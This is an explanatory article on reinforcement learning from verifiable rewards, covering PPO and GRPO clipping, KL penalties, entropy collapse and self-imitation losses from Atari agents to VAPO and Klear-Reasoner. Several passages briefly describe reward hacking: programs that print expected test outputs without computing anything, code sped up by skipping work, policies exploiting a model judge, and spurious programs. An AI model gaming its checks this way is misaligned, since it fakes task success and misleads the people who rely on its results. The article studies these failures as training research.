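# Training on a model's own verified successes during reinforcement learning

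## Reinforcement learning from a verifier and the ways a model can drift

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on tasks whose results a program can check. The model attempts a problem several times, a checker marks each attempt right or wrong, and the training algorithm makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Developers use it mainly for mathematics, programming and tool use. It is the main technique behind "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1.

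Some recipes add a second loss to this procedure, called the self-imitation term, which directly raises the probability of the model's own correct attempts. Its supporters hope it will help the model learn as much as possible from each correct attempt at a hard problem, since these are rare and take a lot of compute to find. They also hope that continuing to train on what worked will make the model less likely to drift away from it. Whether this second hope is reasonable depends largely on what "drift" means.

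### One prompt, eight attempts

A model is being trained on the prompt "A train covers 150 km in two and a half hours. What is its average speed in km/h?" The model is called the *policy*. It is a probability distribution over outputs given a prompt, written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. It produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time by assigning a probability to every possible next token and sampling one. A complete output sampled this way is a *rollout*. Suppose the trainer samples eight rollouts and two of them end in 60.

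The *verifier* compares each final answer with the stored one and returns 1 or 0. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, distinguishes this answer matching from running generated code against unit tests and from checking constraints such as format. For a programming prompt, the loop is the same except that tests replace the stored answer. The verifier checks only what its author wrote a check for, so a program that prints the expected test outputs without computing anything also earns a 1. A rollout that is accepted although it does not do what the prompt asks is a *false success*.

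Each rollout then gets an *advantage*, which measures how much better or worse it scored than expected. The trainer raises the probabilities of the rollout's tokens if the advantage is positive and lowers them if it is negative. It then samples the next batch from the updated policy, and the loop repeats for hundreds or thousands of steps.

Ordinary supervised training raises the probability that the policy gives to a text, without using scores. It does this by lowering the text's *negative log-likelihood* (NLL), which is minus the log of that probability. If the policy gives the three tokens of a short answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the whole answer has probability 0.36 and an NLL of about 1.02.

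### PPO, GRPO and clipping

Sampling is slow, so trainers like to take several gradient steps on the same rollouts. Done naively this often produces destructively large updates, as Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, observed. Their method, PPO, maximises a clipped objective (the loss is the same expression with a minus sign):

$$L^{\mathrm{CLIP}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(r_t(\theta)\,\hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_t(\theta),\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big]$$

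Here $\mathbb{E}_t$ is an average over the sampled tokens and $\hat A_t$ is the estimated advantage at token $t$. The ratio $r_t(\theta)$ is the probability the policy gives that token now, divided by the probability it gave when the rollout was sampled, so it starts at 1. The clip function limits the ratio to between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is usually 0.2. With that value, the objective for a token with a positive advantage stops increasing once the ratio passes 1.2, so the token no longer affects the gradient. The same happens for a token with a negative advantage once the ratio falls below 0.8. Because the objective takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms, a token whose ratio has moved in the wrong direction still contributes a gradient that corrects it.

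Schulman and colleagues compared methods on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The average score was −0.39 without any restraint and 0.82 with clipping at 0.2. One task accounted for most of the low average in the unrestrained case.

Clipping restricts unlikely tokens more than likely ones, though. *DAPO* (2025), an open recipe for mathematical reasoning from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, shows that at $\epsilon=0.2$ a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before the clip takes effect, while a token at 0.9 has a ceiling of 1.08, which it can never reach because probabilities stop at 1. Likely tokens can therefore approach certainty while unlikely ones gain probability slowly. To counter this, *DAPO* raises the upper limit to 0.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.2, a change it calls Clip-Higher. The clip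 also compares the policy only with the version that sampled the current batch, so many small updates, each within the limit, can still move the policy far from where it started.

To know what score to expect, PPO trains a second network, the value model, which is typically about as large as the policy. GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without it and compares each rollout with the others for the same prompt:

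$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

$R_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, $G$ is the number of rollouts in the group, and every token of rollout $i$ receives the same advantage. When rewards are 0 or 1 and a share $p$ of the group succeeds, Mroueh shows that a correct rollout gets $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and a wrong one gets $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. For groups of eight this gives:

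| Correct rollouts out of 8 | Advantage of a correct one | Advantage of a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 (the train prompt) | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

So GRPO already gives a rare success a large weight, which somewhat weakens the case for an extra term to make better use of rare successes. In the last row, all the rollouts scored the same, so there is nothing to learn from them. *DAPO* discards groups that are all correct or all wrong and samples more prompts until the batch is full.

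### Entropy and pass@k

*Entropy* measures how spread out the next-token probabilities are: $H=-\sum_v \pi(v)\log\pi(v)$, summed over the possible tokens $v$. An even split between two tokens has entropy 0.69, and a 99-to-1 split has 0.06. *Entropy collapse* occurs when the policy's average entropy falls fast and stays low. In early runs with plain PPO and GRPO, *DAPO* found that the rollouts in some groups became nearly identical. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) traces the collapse mainly to tokens with positive advantages. A self-imitation term could worsen the collapse because it only pushes token probabilities up.

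*Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled outputs is correct. At high $k$, it reflects variety in a model's outputs that average accuracy misses. For example, a model that always solves half of its problems and never solves the other half averages 50%, while a model that has a 30% chance of solving any problem on each try averages 30%. With 16 tries per problem, the first model still solves only half, but the second solves more than 99%. Real models show a smaller gap between average accuracy and pass@16. *ARMOR* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model averages 37% on the 2024 AIME, an American competition exam, and reaches 56% at pass@16.

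### Four meanings of drift

The oldest meaning is plain distance from the starting model. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for a policy and a reference model is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

with $x$ the prompt and $y$ an output drawn from the policy. Distance matters because of what the model may forget on the way. *RL's Razor* (2025) concludes that the loss of earlier skills follows the KL divergence from the base policy, measured on the new task. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a looser link: a correlation of 0.52 between divergence and lost performance on other tasks, with some larger moves doing less harm than smaller ones. Distance looks more like a warning sign than the damage itself.

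A policy can also drift by losing entropy. In *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains models to write database queries, entropy in a run without a KL penalty fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 within 40 steps, and accuracy then levelled off. Numerical errors may explain some reports of entropy collapse. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrected such errors in one agent-training setup where entropy had collapsed under the DAPO algorithm, and entropy then rose rapidly under DAPO.

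Accuracy can peak and then fall while the training curve looks healthy, and only a held-out test reveals this kind of drift. When Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO, the reward on training problems climbed steadily, but accuracy on the AIME peaked around step 140 and then declined. Both were scored on answer correctness, so a faulty verifier does not explain the gap. They think the policy had settled on patterns that earn reward on the training problems but do not carry over to others. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on failed training runs, Verma (2026) mentions a reward that rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

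The last meaning concerns rewards with more than one part. *DAPO* subtracts points for overlong answers, and *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the report on a large open model, combines correctness with a length penalty and a reward for keeping to one language. Any secondary goal gives the policy another way to increase its reward. If the reward favors speed, for example, a program can become faster by leaving out part of the work. The total reward and the secondary score may both keep rising while the outputs stop doing the task.

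These kinds of drift can occur separately. A reasoning model may move far from its starting point and become much better as a result, and a policy may keep its entropy while learning to take shortcuts. A remedy for one kind of drift may not necessarily affect the others.

### The KL penalty and why recipes weaken it

An *anchor* is a term meant to keep the policy near behaviour already known to be good. The usual one is a penalty of $\beta$ times the KL divergence from a fixed reference model. It came into use to stop policies from over-optimising learned reward models. PPO-style training from human feedback traditionally subtracts the penalty from the reward at each token. GRPO adds it to the loss, and *DeepSeekMath* set $\beta$ to 0.04.

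In theory, a model trained with the penalty can approach full accuracy without losing variety among its correct outputs. The policy that best trades reward against divergence is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$. With rewards of 0 and 1, every correct output is multiplied by the same factor, so correct outputs keep their proportions to one another. Suppose the starting model solves the train problem by one route 6% of the time, by another 2%, and fails otherwise. As $\beta$ shrinks, the optimal policy approaches 75% for the first route and 25% for the second. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, in general, the optimal policy approaches the base model restricted to valid outputs, though no positive $\beta$ quite reaches that limit.

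Training does not reach that point so easily. Huang and colleagues went back to their best checkpoint, made it the reference, and resumed training with different penalties. Values of $\beta$ from 0.001 to 0.1 only delayed the fall in accuracy, while a value of 1.0 stopped both the fall and the learning. They attribute this to the direction of the divergence. Because it averages over what the policy now produces, it penalizes outputs that are unlikely under the reference but barely penalizes the loss of outputs that have disappeared. In the train example, abandoning the second route altogether raises the divergence by about 0.29, which at $\beta=0.001$ subtracts only 0.0003 from a reward that runs from 0 to 1. Noise in the updates can easily outweigh such a small penalty.

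The penalty limits how much the policy changes, but not whether it changes for better or worse. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) makes this point formally, and an experiment in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) is consistent with it. Policies trained to score well with a model judge learned to exploit it, and varying the penalty weight from 0.001 to 0.1 made no real difference to the scores a stronger judge gave them. The setting is different, since a judge is easier to fool than an answer check, but the penalty is the same.

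*DAPO* drops the penalty for moving away from the starting model because a model has to move far from that point to learn long chains of reasoning, which makes the penalty unnecessary. *Learn from the Gap* (2026) notes that many recent works omit it because clipping already restrains the updates. Clipping does restrain each update, but it does much less to limit the total change over many updates. *DeepSeek-V3.2* keeps the penalty but varies its strength by domain, and reports that a weak penalty, or none, can work better in mathematics.

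It is not settled that the penalty should be dropped. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO without the penalty got worse over training when the reward came only at the end. However, those models learned from scratch, and the penalty kept them close to the latest sampling policy instead of a starting model, so the result supports limiting each update more than it supports staying near a fixed reference. *ReToolSQL* applied a small penalty early on and let it decay. Entropy fell more slowly, and accuracy kept improving past the point where the run without a penalty had stalled. ProRL, described in the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), keeps the penalty but periodically resets the reference to a newer policy, and its training stays effective for thousands of steps.

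### Adding the policy's own successes

The self-imitation term takes another approach. It has no reference model, and it adds a supervised loss on whatever the verifier has just accepted:

$$L(\theta)=L_{\mathrm{RL}}(\theta)+\mu\,L_{\mathrm{NLL}}(\theta),\qquad L_{\mathrm{NLL}}(\theta)=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{y\in C}\sum_{t}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

$L_{\mathrm{RL}}$ is the PPO or GRPO loss, $C$ is the set of the policy's own verifier-correct rollouts in the batch, $N$ is the number of tokens they contain, and $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before token $t$. The weight $\mu$ scales the second loss; *VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) used 0.1. For the train prompt, $C$ holds the two rollouts that ended in 60, and the other six contribute only to $L_{\mathrm{RL}}$.

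$L_{\mathrm{NLL}}$ has the same formula as the loss used in supervised fine-tuning on text by humans or stronger models, but here the text comes from the policy itself. An outside solution may contain steps that the policy would almost never take, and fitting them can change the policy a lot. The policy could already produce its own rollouts, so training on them changes it less, but they cannot teach it a solution that it never finds. There is some evidence that the source of the text matters in its own right. *RL's Razor* attributes reinforcement learning's milder forgetting to its use of the policy's own samples, and *Retaining by Doing* found that even plain supervised training causes less forgetting when the text consists of traces produced during reinforcement learning.

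It is less clear whether the term can anchor the policy. Minimising the NLL on samples from a *fixed* reference policy is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence in the opposite direction, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, which does heavily penalise dropping a route that the reference used. But the samples in $C$ come from the current policy, so they change as it changes. Once the second route to 60 stops appearing among the eight rollouts, the term no longer trains the model towards it. A *replay buffer*, a store of earlier rollouts that later updates reuse, could keep that route in the training data, but the model would then be training on text that it no longer produces.

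## Early self-imitation in games and program synthesis

Between 2016 and 2018, several years before reasoning models existed, researchers in two fields trained policies on successes those policies had produced earlier. Researchers building game-playing agents wanted to use a lucky episode before the agent forgot it. Those training models to turn questions into short programs also had few successes to learn from, and they found that many of these had happened by chance. Both groups kept a replay buffer, so their results are relevant to what happens when a policy trains on successes that it may no longer produce.

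### The 2018 algorithm

In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to pick up a key before opening a door. *Self-Imitation Learning* (Oh, Guo and colleagues, 2018) reports that a standard agent often reached the key in its best episodes but never learned to do so reliably, so it rarely got to try the door. The agent used A2C (advantage actor-critic), a policy-gradient method with a value model like PPO's but no clipping. The paper's method stores the agent's episodes and trains the policy to repeat actions that turned out better than expected.

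The buffer holds triples $(s, a, R)$. Here $s$ is the state of the game, $a$ is the action the agent took, and $R$ is the return, meaning the sum of rewards from that step to the end of the episode, with later rewards counting for less. The value model's estimate of the return from $s$ is $V_\theta(s)$. Self-imitation adds two losses:

$$L_{\text{policy}}=-\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\max(R-V_\theta(s),\,0),\qquad L_{\text{value}}=\tfrac12\max(R-V_\theta(s),\,0)^2$$

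The policy loss is the negative log-likelihood of the stored action, multiplied by the amount by which the return exceeded the value estimate. If the estimate is 2 and the stored action led to a return of 5, the weight is 3. If the action led to a return of 1, the weight is zero and the step has no effect. The value loss moves the estimate up towards 5, so the same step gets a smaller weight next time. Training also samples steps with larger weights from the buffer more often. On Atari, four of these updates followed each ordinary A2C update.

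This weighting is the main difference from the self-imitation term in recent recipes. If rewards are 0 or 1 and $V_\theta$ equals the policy's success rate, a stored success has weight 0.8 on a problem the policy solves 20% of the time and 0.05 on one it solves 95% of the time. The plain NLL term in those recipes gives both the same weight $\mu$.

The weighting also affects which behaviors the buffer can preserve. Suppose the policy now always solves the train problem by the first route and has lost the second. The buffer may still contain the second route, but $R-V_\theta$ is close to zero, so the loss does almost nothing to bring it back. If the policy lost both routes, $V_\theta$ would fall and the stored successes would regain their weight. So the 2018 loss could plausibly protect a success rate, but probably not the variety of ways to succeed. Oh and colleagues tested neither because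 they were interested in exploration.

### Why it ignores bad episodes

One reason to learn only from good episodes is that they can show that a value estimate is too low. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the highest return that any policy could get after taking action $a$ in state $s$. In a deterministic game, if an episode takes $a$ in $s$ and ends with return $R$, then $Q^*(s,a)$ is at least $R$. If the current estimate $Q_\theta(s,a)$ is below $R$, it is too low and training should raise it. If it is above $R$, the episode gives no reason to change it, because the agent may have played badly afterwards. The loss is therefore $\frac12\max(R-Q_\theta,0)^2$, and the method is called *lower-bound Q-learning*.

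Oh and colleagues turn this into a loss on the policy through *soft* Q-learning, where the agent maximises reward plus $\alpha$ times the entropy of its policy. In that setting the three quantities obey

$$Q_\theta(s,a)=V_\theta(s)+\alpha\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

Substituting this into the loss and differentiating gives an update with two parts. One raises $\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ and the other raises $V_\theta(s)$, both in proportion to $\max(R-Q_\theta,0)$. As $\alpha$ goes to zero, $Q_\theta$ approaches $V_\theta$ and the two parts take the form of the two self-imitation losses. The derivation justifies the form of these losses better than their relative weights, because it multiplies the policy part by $\alpha$, which goes to zero, whereas the Atari experiments weighted the policy loss a hundred times more heavily than the value loss.

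A practical advantage of self-imitation is that the episodes can come from any earlier policy. Most methods that reuse old data weight each step by a probability ratio like PPO's, so an action that the policy now rarely takes has almost no effect on the update. Oh and colleagues ran such a method with the same prioritised buffer, and its median score over 49 Atari games was 46.8% of human level, against 96.1% for plain A2C. They suspect that the ratio caused the low score.

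The argument needs a deterministic environment. Suppose one action gives a reward of 10 a tenth of the time and nothing otherwise, while another always gives 2 and so is better on average. If the policy tries both equally often, the value estimate is 1.5, and the first action's lucky episodes get a weight of 8.5 against 0.5 for the second action. Averaged over all tries, the first action's weight is 0.85 against 0.5, so self-imitation favours the worse action. *Learning Self-Imitating Diverse Policies* (2018) lists randomness among the method's limits. *Self-Imitation Learning via Generalized Lower Bound Q-learning* (2020) proves that the method's bias is always upward and describes it as a trade-off for faster convergence. This problem mostly doesn't arise for language models, since an answer checker gives the same text the same score every time, though a reward for measured running time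 would bring some of it back.

### Results on Atari and simulated robots

Oh and colleagues tested their self-imitation agent on seven games where rewards are hard to find. They compared it with three agents that, unlike theirs, earn a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states.

| Game | A2C with self-imitation | Best of the three bonus-based agents |
|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,500 | 273 |
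| Freeway | 34 | 33 |
| Hero | 33,069 | 28,000 |
| Private Eye | 8,684 | 200 |
| Gravitar | 2,722 | 1,600 |
| Frostbite | 6,439 | 5,214 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,400 |

The results in the table are striking for a method that only exploits past experience. Oh and colleagues' explanation is that an agent that reliably gets the key spends more time near the door, and so has more chances to open it by accident.

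Some of these scores depend heavily on the settings. In a second evaluation, over all 49 games, the agent scored 1,100 on Montezuma's Revenge and only 661 on Private Eye. The listed settings differ in how strongly training corrects for replaying the best steps more often. Even so, the median score in that evaluation rose from 96.1% of human level to 138.7%. Self-imitation improved scores on 35 of the 49 games, including many where exploration is easy. In these games, the agent occasionally reached a very high score by chance, and self-imitation let it learn from that score immediately.

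In the second set of experiments, Oh and colleagues added the self-imitation losses to PPO and tested it on six robotics tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. They acknowledge that the losses have no strong theoretical connection to PPO. Self-imitation helped on three of the tasks (Swimmer, Walker2d and Ant). The tasks normally give a reward at every step, so they also tested a harder version that gave rewards only every 20 steps. PPO did worse on this version both with and without self-imitation, but the advantage from self-imitation grew. This fits the idea that copying successes matters most when rewards are rare, as they usually are in RLVR.

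### When it settles on a poor strategy

Self-imitation cannot help until the agent has had some success. The agent never scored a point on Venture during training, so the buffer contained nothing worth copying.

Small early rewards can also keep an agent from learning to reach later ones. Oh and colleagues built a grid world with a key, a door and a treasure, then put two apples worth one point each near the start. Many agents learned to collect only the apples. Only the agent that combined self-imitation with a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states consistently learned to collect everything within the time limit.

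Something similar happened on a few Atari games, where the agent learned faster at first and then got stuck. It finished with 31,309 points on Star Gunner, against 57,372 for plain A2C, and with 311 on James Bond, against 399. Oh and colleagues attributed this to too much exploitation early in training. Using fewer self-imitation updates, or lowering their weight later in training, fixed the problem. They suggested that future methods should adjust the amount of imitation automatically.

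*Memory Based Trajectory-conditioned Policies for Learning from Sparse Rewards* (Guo, Choi et al., 2019), which shares two authors with the 2018 work, reports the same problem further into Montezuma's Revenge. Each key opens only one door. An agent that copies its best episodes uses its keys on nearby doors for quick points and has none left for the doors it must open to clear the level. The paper's agent therefore stores the best route to each of many different places, including those where it has earned little reward so far, and sometimes heads for rarely visited ones. It outperformed self-imitation on several games and mazes with this kind of problem, which is fairly good evidence that a buffer of only high-scoring episodes is too narrow.

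### Right answers for the wrong reason

*Semantic parsing* means translating a question into a program, such as a database query, that computes the answer. Writing correct programs for thousands of questions is expensive, so researchers often had only the questions and their answers. They ran each program the model wrote and compared its result with the known answer, much as a verifier does now.

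In *Neural Symbolic Machines* (2016), Liang, Berant and colleagues trained a small network to write programs that query Freebase, a large database of facts. REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, learned slowly and often got stuck because an untrained model hardly ever writes a working program, so they also used *iterative maximum likelihood*. The current model searches for programs that give the right answer, and the trainer records the best one found so far for each question (the shortest, if several score equally). The model then trains on those programs with the ordinary NLL loss, and the search repeats with the improved model.

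Their best system combined the two methods. It used iterative maximum likelihood to find good programs, discarded the trained weights, and ran REINFORCE from a fresh start with the best known program for each question always among the candidates, at a probability of at least 0.1. Starting from the likelihood-trained weights had worked less well. The combined system scored 67.2 on held-out questions, against 60.1 for iterative maximum likelihood and 47.8 for REINFORCE alone. (The score is F1, which measures the overlap between the returned answers and the correct ones.)

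Liang and colleagues compare this with a machine translation system that also mixed the two objectives, "because anchoring the model to some high-reward outputs stabilizes training". This is an early form of the idea that a self-imitation term could stabilize training. However, the translation system was anchored to human translations, which do not change as the policy changes. The Freebase scores also cannot separate the effect of greater stability from the simpler benefit of having a working program to learn from.

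Training on every program that passes can mislead a model, because a program can pass by accident. If someone died in the town where they were born, a query for their place of birth returns the right answer to a question about their place of death. A model trained on that query learns something false about the word "died". Researchers call these accidental successes *spurious programs*, and much the same kind of false success later turned up in benchmarks for GPU code.

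Spurious programs, which give the right result without doing what the description says, can also far outnumber correct ones. In *From Language to Programs*, Guu, Pasupat and colleagues (2017) worked with short descriptions of a change in a scene, such as a man in a yellow hat stepping to the left of a woman dressed in blue. A program that moves whoever is wearing a red shirt to position 1 may produce the same final scene. The researchers found an average of at least 1,600 programs per example that gave the right result, nearly all of them spurious.

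### How the two losses treat a fluke

In a toy example, a model has to learn what "times" means. It writes × with probability $q$ and + with probability $1-q$. It trains on two questions, "What is two times two?" and "What is two times three?" Both operations pass on the first question, since 2+2 is also 4, but only × passes on the second.

Policy gradient maximises the expected reward, which is 1 on the first question whatever $q$ is, and $q$ on the second. The total, $1+q$, is highest at $q=1$. The first question doesn't affect the outcome, so the model learns to multiply from the second alone.

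Maximum likelihood treats every stored success as a text to reproduce. The buffer holds 2×2, 2+2 and 2×3, so the objective is

$$2\log q+\log(1-q)$$

which is highest at $q=2/3$. Asked for three times five, the trained model would add a third of the time. More training does not help, because the loss on 2+2 grows without limit as its probability approaches zero. (Always taking the most likely program would hide the error here, but not where the stored flukes outnumber the real successes.)

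The 2+2 program comes from *Memory Augmented Policy Optimization for Program Synthesis and Semantic Parsing*, where Liang, Norouzi and colleagues (2018) use it to argue against adding a likelihood term to the expected reward. Today's recipes use nearly the same objective, but their self-imitation term uses fresh rollouts instead of stored programs. Fresh rollouts contain common programs more often than rare ones, so training on them does not push all successful programs towards equal probability.

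Their alternative, MAPO, keeps the buffer but gets rid of the likelihood term. It splits the expected reward into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[R]=\pi_B\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{inside}}[R]+(1-\pi_B)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{outside}}[R]$$

$\pi_B$ is the total probability that the current policy gives to the programs in the buffer. The trainer can go through the stored programs one by one and sample only from the rest, which makes the gradient less noisy. Each stored program is weighted by its current probability, so the model can abandon a spurious one. But $\pi_B$ is almost zero at the start, when the successes matter most, so MAPO sets a minimum for it. This minimum biases the gradient early on, but it almost never applies once the model is reasonably good.

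On WikiTableQuestions, a set of questions about Wikipedia tables, MAPO reached 42.3% accuracy on development questions, against 36.8% for iterative maximum likelihood. On WikiSQL, which has simpler questions, the scores were closer, at 72.2% and 70.1%. REINFORCE and MAPO without its minimum weight on early successes both stayed below 10% on both datasets. The extra weight was evidently essential, and the choice between likelihood and expected reward mattered less. Liang and colleagues argue against the mixed objective but did not test it, so these results are stronger evidence against training on likelihood alone than against adding a small likelihood term.

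Guu and colleagues point out that expected reward has its own weakness. If a spurious program is 100 times as probable as the correct one, about 99% of the gradient goes towards the spurious program, although both earn the same reward. The policy then samples the spurious program even more often and may never find the correct one. The second question in the arithmetic example prevents this only if the policy samples × often enough to learn from it. Guu and colleagues expect other examples to help in this way generally, because correct programs follow a consistent pattern across questions and spurious ones mostly do not.

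One experiment gave all successful programs for a question equal weight, which moves the update closer to maximum likelihood. Accuracy rose from 33.5% to 42.4% in the domain with the most complicated programs, but fell from 34.3% to 23.5% in a simpler domain. The researchers suspect that equal weights help while the policy is still unreliable and hurt later.

Agarwal, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Generalize from Sparse and Underspecified Rewards*, offer a way to reconcile these findings. Maximizing likelihood spreads probability over all known successes, which helps the model discover more of them, while maximizing expected reward lets it concentrate on programs that work across many questions. In their experiments, iterative maximum likelihood found more successful programs than MAPO, so they used it to fill the buffer and then trained with MAPO to select among them. They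 also learned an additional reward from features such as program length, adjusting it to improve accuracy on held-out questions. *Policy Shaping and Generalized Update Equations for Semantic Parsing from Denotations* (2018) proposes another remedy for spurious programs. Agarwal and colleagues still considered it an open problem to distinguish deliberate successes from accidental ones without human help.

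### What later work confirmed and changed

The 2018 game-playing algorithm had many successors. The survey *Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) already described self-imitation as a branch of its own, with variants including one in which two agents copy each other's good experiences. Agents built on language models later used stored successes too.

Some later methods copy whole episodes instead of picking individual steps out of the buffer, as the original algorithm does. Dai, Liu and Bharath (2020), in *Episodic Self-Imitation Learning with Hindsight*, report that picking individual steps works poorly on robot-control tasks with rare rewards. Chaudhary, Behera and Mondal (2026), in *Match or Replay*, reach a similar conclusion with PPO. Their "replay" method keeps up to ten successful episodes and, usually 30% of the time, trains on one of them instead of a new one. It applies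 the normal PPO loss to the old episode as if the current policy had just produced it, so it has no separate NLL term.

Chaudhary and colleagues tested the replay method in 3D arenas where the agent sees only what is in front of it and earns a reward only for reaching a goal. Plain PPO sometimes reached the goal but failed to learn from it, while the replay method did learn. The 2018 algorithm, adapted to this setting, did worse than plain PPO. They attribute this to its need for either frequent rewards or a full view of the state.

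They attribute PPO's failure to policy drift, in which frequent updates on new data overwrite the behaviour that had succeeded. The game-playing work comes closest to testing the anchor idea here, but the experiments track reward, not how the policy changed. Replay would help whether PPO had learned the behaviour and then lost it or had never learned it properly from so few successes.

The MuJoCo results supported the earlier warning about too much imitation. Performance was best when imitation made up 10% to 30% of training, and usually worse when it made up more. Chaudhary and colleagues also combined replay with a bonus for unfamiliar states. Compared with published scores for the bonus without replay, the combination scored 11.7% higher on Gravitar and 9.3% higher on Solaris. On Venture, where the 2018 agent had never scored, it reached 1,813 points, slightly below the 1,859 for the bonus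 alone.

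## VAPO and what the added likelihood term does to each update

In April 2025, ByteDance's Seed team used self-imitation to train a reasoning model. Their method, VAPO, makes seven changes to PPO to adapt it to mathematical problems that need long chains of reasoning. The team traces one of these changes to the 2018 game-playing algorithm, but VAPO resembles that algorithm only loosely because it lacks the replay buffer and the extra weight for surprising successes.

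### A loss for scarce correct answers

A learned reward model gives graded scores, but a verifier usually returns only 0 or 1. *VAPO* points out that long reasoning makes successes even scarcer, because each attempt takes more compute and fewer attempts end in a correct answer. On a hard prompt nearly every rollout fails, and lowering the probability of one wrong answer after another is a slow way to find the right one. The policy must stay uncertain enough to sample correct answers occasionally, and training must use each one as fully as possible.

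Three of the seven changes address this. VAPO takes Clip-Higher from DAPO so that unlikely tokens can gain probability faster. It samples 512 prompts sixteen times each instead of 8,192 prompts once, so the trainer can compare right and wrong attempts at the same problem. It also adds the self-imitation term, called "positive example LM loss" (LM stands for language model), with $\mu$ set to 0.1.

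*VAPO* justifies the term as a way to use correct answers efficiently. Later readers introduced the idea that it prevents drift. *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of VAPO* (2025), a theoretical critique, describes the loss as a way to keep the policy from drifting too far from fluent language.

### Six points on one exam

The team trained Qwen2.5-32B, a pre-trained model with no supervised fine-tuning on reasoning, and tested it on the 2024 AIME, averaging 32 attempts at each problem. They then removed the changes one at a time:

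| Version | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Full VAPO | 60 |
| Without sixteen rollouts per prompt | 55 |
| Without the self-imitation term | 54 |
| Without equal weight for every token | 53 |
| Without Clip-Higher | 46 |
| Without length-adaptive advantages | 45 |
| Without separate advantage settings for policy and value model | 33 |
| Without pre-training the value model | 11 |
| Plain PPO | 5 |

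DAPO, which has no value model, scored 50 from the same starting model. Most of VAPO's gain over plain PPO depends on getting the value model to work, and the self-imitation term is one of the smaller contributions.

The exam has 30 problems, so six points is about two problems. Each score averages 960 attempts, so chance in sampling could move it by only a point or two. Differences between training runs are a bigger worry. Three runs of the full recipe all peaked at 60 or 61, but the comparison has only one score for each reduced version. *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025), a report on a larger model from the same team, says that two reinforcement learning runs of a reasoning model sometimes differ by as much as 10 points. It also says that VAPO and DAPO make training much more consistent. The term probably helped in this setting, but the size of the benefit is uncertain, and the ablation covers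 only one model, one exam and one value of $\mu$.

Late in training, VAPO's entropy fell below DAPO's. *VAPO* acknowledges that this may hinder exploration, but considers the stability worth that risk because the final score was high. The self-imitation term may have contributed to the fall, but the comparison can't isolate its effect because the two recipes also estimate advantages differently.

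### Later recipes and an attempt at replication

*Seed1.5-Thinking* uses the same term in a model with 200 billion parameters, of which 20 billion are active for any one token, but does not test the term separately. On another model, with 150 billion parameters, the whole VAPO recipe scored 79% on AIME against DAPO's 73% after a limited number of steps, so the recipe's advantage is not specific to Qwen2.5-32B. The report also shows a drawback to imitating successes before reinforcement learning. When the team started from a model already fine-tuned on filtered samples, progress levelled off sooner and the final score was 54% instead of 58%.

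The word "anchor" comes from Su, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Klear-Reasoner*, a report on an 8-billion-parameter model from the Chinese video company Kuaishou. They believe that the term keeps the policy's outputs within a reasonable distribution, which "helps mitigate reward hacking behavior and enhances training stability". (Reward hacking means earning reward without doing the task, so false successes are one form of it.) They also tried several weights, training for 100 steps each time:

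| Weight of the term | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 73.5 | 64.6 |
| 0 | 78.1 | 68.0 |
| 0.05 | 77.8 | 69.5 |
| 0.1 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
| 0.2 | 78.4 | 69.6 |

At its best weight, the term adds 1.2 points on one exam and 2.4 on the other. Sampling noise could produce differences close to these, though all three weights did better than a weight of zero on the 2025 exam. Su and colleagues attribute the decline at 0.2 to overfitting on a small number of correct samples, which leaves the policy less able to learn from failures and to explore. That is plausible, but a drop of about one point is weak evidence for it. The table measures accuracy, so it doesn't test their belief about reward hacking, and 100 steps gives a policy little time to drift.

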